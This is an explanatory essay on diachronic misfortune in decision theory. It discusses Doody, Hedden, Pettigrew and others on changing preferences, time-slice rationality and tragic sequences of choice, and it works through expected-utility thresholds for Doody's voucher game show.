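# Diachronic misfortune: when changing values make a sequence of choices go badly

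## Choosing in sequence when preferences can change

In the theory of rational choice, you suffer diachronic misfortune when you carry out a series of actions whose outcome is worse, in your own view, than that of another series you could have carried out. The philosopher Ryan Doody introduced the term ("diachronic" means "across time") in *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality* (2019) and tried to explain why some cases of it strike people as irrational while others do not.

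A sequence of choices commonly goes badly because the person's preferences change along the way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes a worker who wants to save for a decent retirement but, each time a chance to save comes close, prefers to spend the money on one more small indulgence. No single indulgence ruins her, but she may still reach old age without savings, even though she planned to avoid that. Philosophers disagree about whether such a person is irrational and, if she is, at what moment. They debate this in the terms of decision theory, the study of how a rational person chooses given what they want and believe.

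### Preference, credence and expected utility

To prefer one outcome to another is to want it more. Philosophers in this debate often call preferences "values". A *utility* is a number that represents how much a person wants an outcome. Preferred outcomes have higher utilities, and a larger gap between two utilities means a stronger preference. A *credence* is a degree of belief, from 0 (certain that something is false) to 1 (certain that it is true).

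Suppose that on Monday you are deciding whether to buy a ticket for an open-air concert on Saturday. You would love a dry concert (utility 10), you would hate a wet one (−5), and staying out of the whole thing leaves you where you are (0). Your credence that Saturday will be dry is 0.7. If you buy the ticket and go whatever the weather, the *expected utility* of buying is the average of the two possible results, each weighted by your credence in it:

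0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−5) = 5.5

That is greater than 0, so you should buy. The same holds as long as your credence in a dry Saturday is above one third, where the two weighted terms cancel. The choice of scale makes no difference, since buying is still better if you double every utility or add 100 to each.

Brian Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, gives the general formula, in which A is the act, the Oᵢ are its possible outcomes, P is credence and U is utility:

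EU(A) = Σ P(Oᵢ | A) · U(Oᵢ)

A choice can be right by this standard and still turn out badly. Hedden imagines that your friend has a headache and you have some pills that you have good reason to believe are painkillers, but which are actually rat poison. In one sense you ought not to give your friend the pills, but in another sense you ought to, because that sense of "ought" depends on what you believe about the world. Expected utility goes with this belief-dependent sense. If you buy the concert ticket and it rains, you haven't necessarily made a mistake.

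### Reading a decision tree backwards

Most plans involve more than one choice, and a tree is the usual way to draw them. Time runs from left to right. A square marks a point where you choose, a circle marks a point where something outside your control happens, and every path ends in an outcome.

You solve the tree from right to left, starting with the last choice on each path. You work out what you would do there, replace the choice with the value of the result, then move one step back and repeat.

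Suppose you can wait to see Saturday's weather before deciding whether to go, and staying at home wastes the price of the ticket (−2). If Saturday is dry, you will go, because 10 is better than −2. If it is wet, you will stay at home, because −2 is better than −5. So on Monday the ticket is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−2) = 6.4, up from 5.5 when you had to go regardless.

The calculation assumes that your utilities are the same on both days. You use Monday's preferences to predict Saturday's choice, so the prediction is good only if you still have those preferences on Saturday.

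### New information and new values

In the concert example, your preference about going changes, but your ranking of the possible outcomes doesn't. Throughout, you prefer a dry concert to an evening at home, and an evening at home to a wet concert. On Monday you want to go to Saturday's concert, and when you see the rain you want to stay in, because you have learned that the concert would be wet.

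Doody gives a similar case. Someone who slightly prefers a beach holiday to a skiing holiday learns from their doctor that they are allergic to salt water, so they choose skiing. This isn't fickle, because they never wanted a beach holiday with an allergic reaction. But if they had learned nothing new and had simply started thinking about the slopes and come to want skiing more, they would have undergone a *value shift*, a change in what a person fundamentally prefers and not merely in what they believe.

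We can tell the two apart by describing the outcomes so completely that nothing about them remains to be learned, then asking whether the person's ranking of them has changed. Hedden calls a ranking of such maximally specific possibilities "ultimate preferences", according to *Reasons without Humans* (Lenman 2017), a review of his later book. A value shift changes a person's ultimate preferences, while new information changes their credences instead.

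The test can be hard to apply. Richard Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, describes someone who prefers a rollercoaster to a vintage steam train at twenty, and the train at ninety. Perhaps this person wanted physical pleasure throughout, and only their body changed. Some theorists explain all apparent changes of preference in this way. Pettigrew doubts that the explanation works for someone who now prefers a life of friends and volunteering, but knows that they would prefer life as a parent if they adopted a child. It is hard to see what single thing they could want throughout that would count against parenthood before the adoption and in favour of it afterwards.

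Value shifts can be slow or sudden, and a person can often see them coming. Pettigrew mentions the recruit who dislikes conformity but joins the police knowing that recruits nearly always take on the values of their workplace. Shifts can also be brief. The worker who never saves illustrates the well-studied tendency to give a reward more weight the nearer it is. Suppose the pull of a reward equals its size divided by one plus the number of days until it arrives, and you can have either a treat of size 50 or a benefit of size 100 that arrives ten days after the treat would. Twenty days before the treat, the pulls are 50/21 ≈ 2.4 and 100/31 ≈ 3.2, so you favour the larger benefit. On the day of the treat, they are 50 and 100/11 ≈ 9.1, so you now favour the treat, even though you have learned nothing new about either reward.

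### Five minutes on social media

Pettigrew uses a small case of temptation to show how a foreseen reversal of preferences affects a decision tree. It is 1pm and you have been working all morning. You want to spend five minutes on social media, but you know that once you log on you will want to stay for thirty, and that your original preferences will return after you log off.

At 1pm you choose whether to log on. If you do, then at 1:05pm you choose whether to log off. You can therefore spend no time, five minutes, or thirty minutes online. If you log on, your preferences are as follows.

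| Time | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1pm | five minutes | none | thirty minutes |
| 1:05pm | thirty minutes | five minutes | none |
| 1:31pm | five minutes | none | thirty minutes |

If you never log on, you keep the 1pm ranking throughout.

A *naive* chooser always acts on their current preferences, without predicting their later choices. At 1pm they want five minutes and see that they can get them only by logging on, so they log on. At 1:05pm they want thirty minutes, so they stay. By 1:31pm they have the outcome they ranked last before they started and now rank last again.

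A *sophisticated* chooser works backwards through the tree, but unlike in the concert example, they need two rankings. They use the 1:05pm ranking to predict what they will do at 1:05pm, and the 1pm ranking to judge the result. They predict that they will stay on if they log on, so logging on amounts to choosing thirty minutes. At 1pm they prefer none to thirty, so they leave the phone alone.

This spares them the worst outcome but also rules out the best. To spend only five minutes online, they would have to log off at 1:05pm, but by then they will want something else, and they cannot make that choice at 1pm. Pettigrew therefore considers sophisticated choice only a partial solution. Hedden reasons in the same way about a Professor Procrastinate, who has been invited to write an article. Accepting and writing it would be best, but the professor believes that if he accepted he would never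 write it, which would be worse than declining. Hedden concludes that he should decline. For Hedden, "accept and then write" is not an alternative to declining, because your options at a time are only the decisions you can make at that time, and a decision you expect not to carry out is either unavailable or not worth making. If the professor had no good evidence that he would never write the article, Hedden would fault his belief, but would still say that he made the right choice given that belief.

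Pettigrew's chooser is certain of the reversal. A less certain chooser has to compare expected utilities. For example, the utilities by the 1pm ranking might be 10 for five minutes, 4 for none and 0 for thirty. If your credence that you will want to stay on is 0.3, logging on has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, which is more than 4, so a sophisticated chooser logs on. Once that credence passes 0.6, logging on has a lower expected utility than not logging on.

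A sophisticated chooser can also change the tree by removing a later option in advance, which is called *binding*. Odysseus did this when he had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. At 12:59pm you could install an app that logs you off after five minutes. You will then log on at 1pm and get your five minutes, whereas without the app you will end up with none. On the utilities above, the app is worth installing if its expense and bother lower your utility by less than 6. You still do not reach the outcome you wanted most, which was five minutes and no app.

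A *resolute* chooser adopts the plan that is best by their 1pm preferences, "log on, then log off", and logs off at 1:05pm even though they would by then rather stay. The economist and philosopher Edward McClennen defended this kind of choice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he and David Gauthier hold that being rational means following the way of deliberating that serves your concerns best, even where it leads to an action that, taken alone, serves them less well.

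Pettigrew thinks resolute choice is too strict. As soon as you can form a plan for your whole life, you will adopt the one that best satisfies your preferences at that time, and from then on it would be irrational to act on new preferences. It is hard to see why an earlier self should have that much control. A milder rule would bind you only to a plan that you will consider best at every time it covers, but there is no such plan in the social-media case, because your preferences at 1pm favour logging off and your preferences at 1:05pm favour staying on.

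Michael Bratman, another defender of planning, adds a condition about regret. Roughly, you should not depart from a plan if you will regret doing so at the plan's end. This handles the social-media case fairly well, since at 1:31pm you will wish you had logged off. It helps less when a change in values lasts. Someone who plans at twenty-five to stay childless, and later develops a lasting desire for a family, may never regret changing the plan.

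### Requirements at a time and across time

A resolute chooser logs off at 1:05pm because of something they decided at 1pm. To ask whether rationality can ever require this, we need to distinguish two kinds of requirement. A *synchronic* requirement concerns how your attitudes and choices fit together at one time. *A Reply to the Synchronist* (Podgorski 2016) lists as examples having consistent beliefs and having credences that obey the laws of probability. A *diachronic* requirement concerns how your attitudes and choices fit together across times. The usual example is conditionalization, which requires that when you learn E, your new credence in any claim equal your earlier credence in that claim on the supposition of E.

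A rule can mention your past plans without being diachronic. Doody contrasts a rule to follow through on the plans you made yesterday with a rule to follow through on the plans you now believe you made yesterday. Only the first is diachronic, because you can check your compliance with the second from your present standpoint, even if your memory is wrong. He calls a requirement *irreducibly* diachronic if you can break it without breaking any synchronic requirement at any time.

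*Time-slice rationality* is the view that there are no such requirements. The name comes from Hedden, and a time slice is a person as they are at a moment: you now, or you last Tuesday. Hedden, in *Time-Slice Rationality*, builds the view from two theses:

- **Synchronicity.** The attitudes you ought to have at a time do not depend directly on the attitudes you have at any other time.
- **Impartiality.** When it comes to settling what your attitudes should be, your beliefs about your own attitudes at other times play the same role as your beliefs about other people's attitudes.

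That paper deals only with belief. Hedden widens the claim in his book, and Lenman quotes the broader version of synchronicity: "All requirements of rationality are synchronic." Because the paper's version includes the word "directly", it allows yesterday's conclusions to affect what you should think today, provided they do so through your present state of mind, for instance because you remember them.

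Sophisticated choice is easy to reconcile with both theses, since at 1pm you predict what you will do at 1:05pm much as you would predict what a friend would do if you lent them your phone. Resolute choice is harder to reconcile with them, at least if your 1pm plan is supposed to bind you at 1:05pm simply because you made it. Hedden argues for the theses on the grounds that rationality depends on your present perspective, but Podgorski disputes that this argument rules out diachronic requirements.

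Under time-slice rationality, the naive chooser is still at fault at a single time, because they knew at 1pm what logging on would lead to and ignored it. But if you had excellent evidence at 1pm that today you would be happy to stop after five minutes, and then found at 1:05pm that you wanted to stay, logging on and staying on each had the highest expected utility when you chose it. You still lost the half hour, but if synchronicity is true, you may have broken no requirement of rationality.

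## What diachronic misfortune is, and what it is not

Suppose you have a banana and a friend has an apple. You pay your friend five cents to swap, then another five to swap back. You now have the banana you started with and ten cents less. Doody opens his paper with these trades, which he thinks most people will find foolish.

He uses it to illustrate diachronic misfortune. For him, the outcome must be worse "by your own lights" than that of another sequence that was "in some sense" available to you. Here, the better sequence was to refuse both swaps.

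The definition compares whole sequences, so you can suffer misfortune even if no single step looked like a mistake. When you traded the banana and a nickel for the apple, you presumably wanted the apple more than what you gave up. When you paid another nickel to trade back, you wanted the banana more than the apple and the five cents.

### Which other sequences were available?

Once you are ten cents down, you can no longer refuse both swaps, but you could have done so earlier. Doody, in *The Sunk Cost “Fallacy” Is Not a Fallacy*, calls an outcome *diachronically accessible* to you if you faced earlier choices and would have reached it by choosing differently.

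You can find these outcomes on a decision tree. You start with the whole tree, mark the path you have taken, and erase the branches where chance events turn out differently than they actually did. The outcomes still on the tree are the accessible ones.

In the concert example, you bought the ticket, Saturday is wet, and you stay at home, having wasted the price (−2). Removing the branches on which Saturday is dry leaves the wet concert (−5), staying at home with an unused ticket (−2) and never having bought one (0). The dry concert (10) was the best outcome on Monday's tree, but it doesn't count because nothing you did could have produced it. You could have chosen not to buy a ticket, which would have been better than what you got, so you have suffered a small misfortune.

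This method assumes that the chance events would have gone the same way whatever you chose. That assumption is safe for the weather but less safe for your state of mind, since having a ticket might affect whether you feel like going. Doody notes the problem but sets it aside because his argument doesn't depend on it. The problem can matter when values shift, because a choice often helps to cause the shift. In the social-media case, you want to stay online for thirty minutes only because you logged on, so it would be odd to hold that desire fixed while imagining that you never did.

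An outcome can be accessible even if you couldn't have known how to reach it or chosen the whole sequence at once. Doody points out that if you can bind yourself at the start, your options are complete sequences, such as "swap and swap back" and "keep the banana". Choosing the first would be plainly irrational at that moment. The words "in some sense" extend the definition to the harder case, where you can choose only one step at a time and must leave the rest to a later self.

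### By your own lights, but when?

The phrase "by your own lights" excludes other people's standards. If your friend thinks you would have been better off with the apple, that doesn't make your trade a misfortune. But if your preferences have changed, the phrase could refer to the earlier ones, the later ones, or both.

The banana trade wastes your money on any reading, as long as you always prefer having ten cents to not having it. When you pay the first nickel, you rank the apple less five cents above the banana, and the banana above the banana less ten cents. When you pay the second, the apple has dropped to the bottom of your ranking, but you still prefer the banana to the banana less ten cents.

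One of Doody's opera cases shows how the readings differ. You find opera tedious but long to be someone who appreciates it, so you pay $100 for a ticket to *La Traviata* in two weeks, hoping this will make you go. By that night your preferences have changed, and you would rather be at home with the $100. If you go anyway, the outcome is worse than never buying the ticket by your later preferences but not by your earlier ones, since you get what you wanted when you bought it. If you stay at home, you have lost $100 and seen no opera, which is worse than never buying the ticket by both sets of preferences.

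A case that Hedden adapts from the philosopher Derek Parfit has a wider range of outcomes. You are a Russian nobleman, twenty years old and fervently left-wing, and you will inherit $100,000 at sixty. You know that by middle age you will be just as fervently right-wing. Today you can sign a binding contract that will give $50,000 of the inheritance to left-wing causes. At sixty, you will be able to give $50,000 to right-wing causes whether or not you signed. If you make both gifts, their effects will cancel out. You rank the four possible outcomes as follows.

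| Outcome | Rank at twenty | Rank at sixty |
|---|---|---|
| Give to the left only | 1 | 4 |
| Give to neither | 2 | 2 |
| Give to both | 3 | 3 |
| Give to the right only | 4 | 1 |

At twenty you prefer to sign, whatever you will do at sixty, and at sixty you prefer to give to the right, whatever you did at twenty. If you act on both preferences, you give away the whole $100,000 to no effect, although at both ages you would rather have kept it.

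At twenty you would most like to give to the left alone, and at sixty to the right alone, so every other outcome is a misfortune by your preferences at that age. An outcome should count as a misfortune by both sets of preferences only if it is worse than the same alternative at both ages. Giving to both sides is the only outcome that meets this condition, since at both ages you would rather keep the money. If the alternative could differ between ages, keeping the money would also count, even though no other outcome is better at both ages.

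Parfit's original story, quoted in Beck's *Parfit and the Russians* (1989), lacks the second gift. A young socialist who will inherit vast estates intends to give the land to the peasants, but fears that his ideals will fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise never to consent, even if he asks. Years later he asks, and she refuses. The young man got exactly what he wanted, so the outcome is a misfortune only by the older man's preferences. In Hedden's version, the outcome is bad by his preferences at both ages because each self can spend money to frustrate the other.

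Doody's definition does not specify whether your earlier or later preferences count, but his use of it suggests that the later ones are enough. He says that you suffer misfortune whatever you do in the second round of his two-round game, although one choice there would give you the outcome you originally wanted most, which is a misfortune only by your new preferences. On this reading misfortune is common, since people often change their minds after spending something on an old aim. The stricter reading, on which one alternative must be better by your preferences at both times, covers fewer cases, but you can apply it without deciding whether your earlier or later values have authority.

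### Misfortunes you can foresee

The nobleman can foresee his loss forty years ahead. Hedden's *Options and Diachronic Tragedy* (2015) uses the term *diachronic tragedy* for cases in which your attitudes lead you to act over time to your own "acknowledged, predictable disadvantage". Hedden takes the word "tragedy" from the theatre, where a protagonist may foresee that his own desires will ruin him and still carry on. The term covers money pumps and diachronic Dutch books, which are series of trades or bets that guarantee you a loss, but also cases that involve no money or betting.

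In his thesis, Hedden calls a sequence of actions "tragic" if there is another possible sequence that you prefer to it at all times. This matches the stricter reading of "by your own lights". He compares such cases to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two prisoners does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, although both are better off if neither betrays than if both do. The nobleman at twenty and the nobleman at sixty are like the two prisoners. If he could bind himself at twenty never to give to the right, he would, and he would get the outcome he then wants most. The trouble therefore arises only if he can't bind himself or doesn't know he can.

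Hedden's chapter describes several other kinds of tragedy:

- Time bias is a preference for having your pains in the past and your pleasures in the future, even at the cost of more pain overall. Suppose a coin toss has given you either four hours of painful surgery on Tuesday and one on Thursday, or none on Tuesday and three on Thursday. You don't know which, and a drug on Wednesday makes you forget whether you had surgery on Tuesday. If you also dislike risk, you will take a pill on Monday and another on Wednesday, because each narrows the gap between the most and the least pain you might still face. Together they add one minute of pain on either schedule.
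- Intransitive preferences run in a circle. You prefer apple pie to blueberry, blueberry to cherry, and cherry to apple. Starting with one of each, you pay ten cents for each of three exchanges and end up with the same three pies and thirty cents less.
- Imprecise preferences leave some options unranked. You prefer neither a scuba trip nor a safari, and adding $50 to one of them would not make you prefer it. You put $50 in the box with the scuba ticket, then take the other box, and so go on safari without the $50 you could have had as well.
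- Infinite decisions can lead to tragedy even if each choice looks clearly right. Satan offers you infinitely many slices of an apple, one after another. Above all you want to go to Heaven, and after that to eat as much apple as possible, but you will go to Hell if you eat infinitely many slices. No single slice makes the difference, so you have reason to eat each one, and if you eat them all you go to Hell.
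- Breaking certain rules for credences can make you accept a series of bets that guarantees a loss. David Lewis argued this for conditionalization, and Bas van Fraassen for Reflection, the rule that your credence in a claim, on the supposition that you will later have credence *n* in it, should be *n*.
- Breaking the sure-thing principle is tragic too, according to an argument by Howard Raiffa. The principle requires you to prefer A to B exactly when you prefer a lottery with A among its prizes to the same lottery with B in A's place.

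Misfortune is broader than tragedy because it need not be foreseeable. Doody remarks that several of Hedden's cases are misfortunes and not tragedies. He doesn't say which, but the scuba and safari case looks like one of them. Your preferences allow you to take the box without the $50, but they equally allow you to take the box with it, so no one can predict the loss from them. Hedden notes that imprecise preferences only permit the bad sequence and do not lead you to it. Doody's two-round game is a variation on this case in which you have a preference, but it changes between the rounds.

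Even the nobleman's loss is not always predictable. Hedden imagines that at twenty you decide to give to the left and never to the right, and fully believe you will stick to this. At sixty you change your mind and give to the right. You lose the same $100,000 as before, but this time you did not expect to. So whether a sequence is a tragedy can depend on what you believed when you began it.

### Regret, lost bets and exploitability

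Misfortune depends only on how you rank the outcomes, unlike regret, which is a feeling. A nobleman who gives only to the right has suffered a misfortune by the values he held at twenty, but he may die without regretting it.

You can also regret a loss that was not a diachronic misfortune. Doody imagines that you go to an opera company's ticket booth just to get change for a $1,000 bill. The clerk mistakenly gives you nine $100 bills and a non-refundable opera ticket that looks like a tenth, and you notice too late. You have reason to be annoyed about the $100, but Doody says you won't suffer diachronic misfortune by staying at home on the night of the opera, since you never chose to buy the ticket.

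He admits in a footnote that this depends on where the decision tree begins. If it includes your decision to change the bill there rather than at the bank across town, then you gambled on the clerk and lost, which is a misfortune after all. The definition is loose here, because if you go back far enough, you can nearly always find a choice that would have avoided a bad result. We therefore need an independent reason for starting the tree at one point rather than another.

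A lost bet always counts as a misfortune, because you would have been better off not betting, even if the bet was fair or heavily in your favour. Doody says that the two main ways to suffer misfortune are to lose a gamble, in a broad sense, and to choose unstably, as if your preferences had shifted. The wasted concert ticket is a misfortune of the first kind, while the opera-goer who stays at home has changed her preferences. Buying fire insurance is also a gamble in this broad sense. If your house never burns down, you would have been richer without the policy, but nobody thinks you were irrational to buy it.

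It can even be rational to choose the option that is more likely to end in misfortune. Suppose your credence that Saturday will be dry is 0.4, and you can wait to see the weather before deciding whether to go. Buying the ticket then has an expected utility of 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × (−2) = 2.8, compared with 0 for not buying it, so you should buy it. But your credence that you will suffer misfortune is 0.6 if you buy the ticket, because you will have wasted the price if it rains, and 0.4 if you don't, because you will have missed a good concert if it stays dry. Someone whose only aim was to make misfortune as unlikely as possible would refuse the ticket and give up 2.8 in expected utility.

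You are *exploitable* if someone could make you a series of offers, each acceptable when made, that together left you with a sure loss. You can be exploitable even if nobody ever makes the offers, but you suffer misfortune only if you actually reach the worse outcome. Misfortune also doesn't require a sure loss, or anyone who gains from it. When you waste the concert ticket, for example, you lose a bet you could have won. The banana trade is closer to exploitation, because a friend who knew your tastes were about to change and change back could plan to collect both nickels.

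Doody holds that you can be "impeccably rational", doing everything that rationality requires at each moment, and still be unlucky enough to suffer misfortune. Satan's apple gives a further reason not to treat misfortune as irrational in itself. If you stop after any finite number of slices, you could have eaten one more and still gone to Heaven, and if you eat infinitely many, you go to Hell. Whatever you do, another sequence would have been better. Unless rationality can demand the impossible, an unavoidable misfortune does not show that you were irrational.

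But the banana trade still looks irrational, while buying fire insurance does not. Predictability cannot fully explain the difference because, as Doody observes, some misfortunes that nobody could foresee also seem irrational. Hedden finds that philosophers have been similarly uneven in judging the tragedies. They have readily condemned intransitive preferences for leading to predictable losses, but have been reluctant to condemn people for changing their preferences or for wanting each slice of Satan's apple. If misfortune is not irrational in itself, we still need to explain why only some cases look irrational.

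## When the first-round choice is permissible

Doody calls his two-round game the Generous Game Show. You are a contestant with two boxes in front of you. Box A contains an all-expenses-paid skiing trip and box B an all-expenses-paid beach holiday, and you know which is which. In Round 1, you put a $50 voucher in one of the boxes. In Round 2, which follows immediately, you pick a box and take home its contents.

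You would be happy with either trip but slightly prefer the beach, so you put the voucher in box B. Then you think about how much fun the slopes would be, and by the time you have to pick, you would rather ski. You take box A and leave the voucher behind.

If you had put the voucher in box A and then taken box A, you would have had the same skiing trip and $50 more. You prefer that outcome both before and after your preferences change, so this is a misfortune even on the stricter reading. By your earlier preferences, skiing without the voucher is the worst of the four outcomes.

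By Round 2 it is too late to ski with the voucher. You can still have the beach and the voucher, which you wanted most in Round 1, but you now want that less than skiing with no voucher. So box A is the better choice by your Round 2 preferences.

The second choice is more open to doubt in Hedden's version of the game, with its scuba trip and safari, because even adding $50 to one option does not settle which you prefer. In *Pick the sugar*, Seamus Bradley thinks it is irrational to put the money in one box and then take the other, and that the second choice is the mistake. He rejects the common principle that you may choose any option as long as you prefer no other option to it. When you cannot rank several such options, he thinks a rational way of picking between them will be consistent with your earlier choice, and so will favour the box with the money.

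Bradley reads both Hedden and Doody as denying that it is irrational to leave the money behind. But his own remedy would not imply that you are irrational in the Generous Game Show, because it applies only when your preferences don't settle which option to choose. He keeps the rule that you must choose an option you strictly prefer to all the others, and in Round 2 you strictly prefer skiing to the beach plus $50. So if you made a mistake at a single time, Round 1 is the place to look for it.

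### How confident you have to be

Whether you should have put the voucher in box B depends on what you expected to do next. If you had been certain that you would take box A, you would have been throwing $50 away. Doody says the choice was permissible as long as you were "reasonably confident" that you would take box B, and he works out in a footnote how much confidence is enough.

He draws two trees of the game. The first contains only your two choices. The second adds a chance point between them, where you find out which trip you now prefer. In Round 1, you can forecast your Round 2 preference but not choose it, as with Saturday's weather in the concert example.

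Let *p* be the shift probability, your credence in Round 1 that you will prefer skiing by the time you pick a box. A and B are the two trips without the voucher, and A+ and B+ are the same trips with it. Each placement of the voucher has two possible outcomes.

| | You still prefer the beach (1 − *p*) | You now prefer skiing (*p*) |
|---|---|---|
| Voucher in box B | B+ (beach and voucher) | A (skiing only) |
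| Voucher in box A | B (beach only) | A+ (skiing and voucher) |

The expected utility of putting the voucher in box B is

p·u(A) + (1 − p)·u(B+)

and the expected utility of putting it in box A is

p·u(A+) + (1 − p)·u(B)

Box B is permissible when the first amount is at least as great as the second. Moving everything about the beach to the left and everything about skiing to the right gives

(1 − p)·[u(B+) − u(B)] ≥ p·[u(A+) − u(A)]

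Each square bracket now contains only what the voucher adds to a trip. Doody assumes that it adds the same utility to both. Call that amount *v*:

(1 − p)·v ≥ p·v

p ≤ 1/2

You will go skiing if you come to prefer skiing, and to the beach if you don't, wherever the voucher is. The utilities of the trips themselves therefore cancel. Your Round 1 choice affects only whether you get the $50, so you should put the voucher with the trip you are more likely to take.

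Suppose you value the skiing trip at $0, as a baseline, and the beach at $80 more, and that *p* is 0.3. Putting the voucher in box B is worth 0.7 × 130 = 91, and putting it in box A is worth 0.3 × 50 + 0.7 × 80 = 71. If you value the beach at $800 more, box B is worth 595 and box A is worth 575. The gap is 20 in both cases, although your preference for the beach is ten times as strong in the second.

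Your present preference therefore matters only as evidence of what you will prefer in Round 2. Doody points out that you might have no strong feelings about the trips in Round 1 and put the voucher in box B just because you predict that you will want the beach. If you want your later self to get what they want, that prediction is reason enough. You could even prefer skiing now and still be right to choose box B, provided you expect to prefer the beach by Round 2.

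Doody glosses his result by saying that you have to think it "more likely than not" that your preference will last, which is slightly stricter than his formula. At exactly *p* = 1/2, you think a shift is as likely as not, but the two placements have the same expected utility, so both are permissible. When *p* is below 1/2, box B has the higher expected utility, so putting the voucher there is required, not just permissible.

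The same cancellation occurs in Hedden's version, though neither he nor Doody points it out. Bradley describes how a person who cannot rank two options can be represented by a set of complete rankings, each filling the gaps differently. The trips cancel out on every one of these rankings, as long as the money is worth the same with either trip and doesn't affect which one you take. So if you suspect that you will end up on safari, you should put the $50 with the safari ticket, even though you cannot compare a safari with a scuba trip. Hedden says you have no preference about where the money goes because the situation is symmetric, but it is no longer symmetric once you have a hunch about which box you will take.

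Doody's result relies on three assumptions: the voucher adds the same amount to either trip, it is never large enough to change which trip you take, and its position doesn't affect what you come to want. He doesn't consider what happens without them, so the thresholds below are this report's own, found by dropping each assumption in turn and redoing his calculation.

### A voucher that is worth more on one trip

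Suppose there is plenty to buy at the ski resort and very little at the beach. Let the voucher add ΔA to the skiing trip and ΔB to the beach holiday. The inequality with the square brackets becomes

(1 − p)·ΔB ≥ p·ΔA

p ≤ ΔB / (ΔA + ΔB)

If the voucher adds 50 to the skiing trip but only 20 to the beach holiday, the threshold is 20/70, or about 0.29. A contestant whose *p* is 0.4 thinks they will probably go to the beach, but should still put the voucher with the skiing trip. It adds 0.4 × 50 = 20 in expectation there, compared with 0.6 × 20 = 12 with the beach holiday. Swapping the two values raises the threshold to about 0.71, so a contestant who thinks they will probably ski may still put the voucher with the beach holiday if their *p* is below that.

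A value shift alone could create this kind of difference. Perhaps when you long to ski, you also care less about money. If you judge the skiing trip by the preferences you will have when you choose it, the shift lowers ΔA and so makes box B easier to justify.

### A voucher that can change which trip you take

Doody describes your preference for the beach as slight, and a slight preference may be worth less than $50. For example, someone who would pay only $10 extra for the beach would rather ski with the voucher than go to the beach without it.

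To see how this affects Round 1, we can measure everything in dollars, assuming that a dollar is worth the same to you throughout. Before any shift, you value the skiing trip at 0 and the beach at *b*. After a shift, you prefer skiing to the beach by *d*. For now, we rate every outcome by your Round 1 preferences.

If *b* and *d* are both above 50, the voucher never changes your choice of trip, and the threshold is still 1/2.

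Now suppose that *b* is below 50 and *d* is above it. If you put the voucher in box A, you will take box A whether or not your preferences shift, so you are sure of skiing with the voucher, which is worth 50. If you put it in box B, you will go to the beach with the voucher if your preferences hold, which is worth *b* + 50. If they shift, you will ski without it, which is worth 0. Box B is therefore permissible when

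(1 − p)·(b + 50) ≥ 50

p ≤ b / (b + 50)

With *b* = 10, the threshold is 1/6. Compared with the safe 50, you gain 10 if your preferences last and lose 50 if they don't, so you need odds of at least five to one that they will last.

If *d* is below 50, you would rather have the beach with the voucher than skiing without it, even after a shift. Putting the voucher in box B therefore guarantees you the beach and the voucher, the outcome you now rank first. This makes box B the better choice at every value of *p*. Even if you were certain that you were about to fall in love with skiing, the voucher would be enough to make you choose the beach.

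| Present margin for the beach (*b*) | Later margin for skiing (*d*) | Box B is permissible when |
|---|---|---|
| above $50 | above $50 | p ≤ 1/2 |
| below $50 | above $50 | p ≤ b/(b + 50) |
| any amount | below $50 | always |

Doody's story doesn't settle which row the contestant belongs in. You gave up $50 to go skiing, so *d* must have turned out to be at least 50, although in Round 1 you may have expected it to be smaller. The value of *b* is less clear. When the prizes are worth thousands of dollars, even a "slight" preference could be worth more than $50. But if your preference was worth only $10, and you expected any shift to be large, you needed to be at least five-sixths confident that it would last.

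A contestant with *b* = 10 and *p* = 0.3 passes Doody's test but fails this one. For them, putting the voucher in box B is worth 0.7 × 60 = 42, which is less than the 50 they could have had for certain. When their preferences shift and they leave the voucher behind, we can criticise them for making a bad bet in Round 1, so we don't need a requirement that holds across time to explain what they did wrong.

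As with the concert ticket, the better choice is also more likely to end in misfortune. If this contestant uses box A, their credence is 0.7 that they will miss out on the beach with the voucher while still preferring it, but that misfortune costs them only $10, compared with $50 for the one they risk with box B.

#### A small difference in a later preference

Economists use similar models for people who choose which options they will have later. You can think of each placement of the voucher as a menu. If you put the voucher in box B, you will later choose between skiing without it and the beach with it. If you put it in box A, you will choose between skiing with it and the beach without it.

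Dekel and Lipman (2012), in *Costly Self-Control and Random Self-Indulgence*, study a model of this kind that they call "random Strotz", after Robert Strotz's 1955 work on temptation. A person has a fixed present utility *u* but doesn't know which preference *w* they will have when they choose from the menu. For each possible *w*, you find the option it would pick from the menu *x* and rate that option by *u*. You then average the ratings, weighting each by the probability μ of that later preference. With a finite number of possible preferences, the value of the menu is

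V(x) = Σ μ(w) · u(the option that w picks from x)

This is how the dollar calculations above work. The later preference picks the trip, while the present one says how good it is.

Dekel and Lipman point out an awkward feature of the version without uncertainty. A later self who is almost indifferent between two options can switch from one to the other after a tiny change in the menu, even when the present self cares a great deal which one they choose. The same thing happens in the voucher game when *d* is close to 50. With *b* = 10 and *p* = 0.3, putting the voucher in box B is worth 60 if *d* is 49 but only 42 if *d* is 51. Box A is worth 50 either way, so a $2 difference in a preference you don't yet have changes which box you should choose now.

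It is hard to believe that anyone could forecast *d* so precisely, and a more realistic forecast removes the jump. Let *q* be your credence that, if your preference shifts, the margin for skiing will be under $50. When *b* is below 50, the condition becomes

p·(1 − q) ≤ b / (b + 50)

The left side is the contestant's credence that they will come to prefer skiing by more than $50. If *p* is 0.3 and they think half of such shifts would be $50 or less, the left side is 0.15, which is just below 1/6. A contestant with *b* = 10 may therefore put the voucher in box B after all. They can do so without being confident that they will still prefer the beach, as long as they are confident that they won't prefer skiing enough to give up the voucher.

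#### Rating the outcomes by later preferences

So far, the contestant has used their original preferences to judge a holiday they would take after those preferences had changed. This makes sense if you see the later preference as a temptation, but you may not see a new enthusiasm for skiing that way.

Another tradition in economics begins with a 1979 model by David Kreps, in which a person chooses a menu now and an option from it later. *How is non-knowledge represented in economic theory?* (2012) describes how models of this type use the person's later utilities to value the menu now. According to *Scrutiny and Conservatism* (2026), this work gives uncertainty about your future tastes as one reason to value flexibility.

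If both margins are above $50, Doody's threshold of 1/2 is the same on either approach. If your preference shifts, you will go skiing no matter which box the voucher is in, so the value your later self puts on skiing appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels. For the same reason, the threshold is still b/(b + 50) when only the later margin is above $50.

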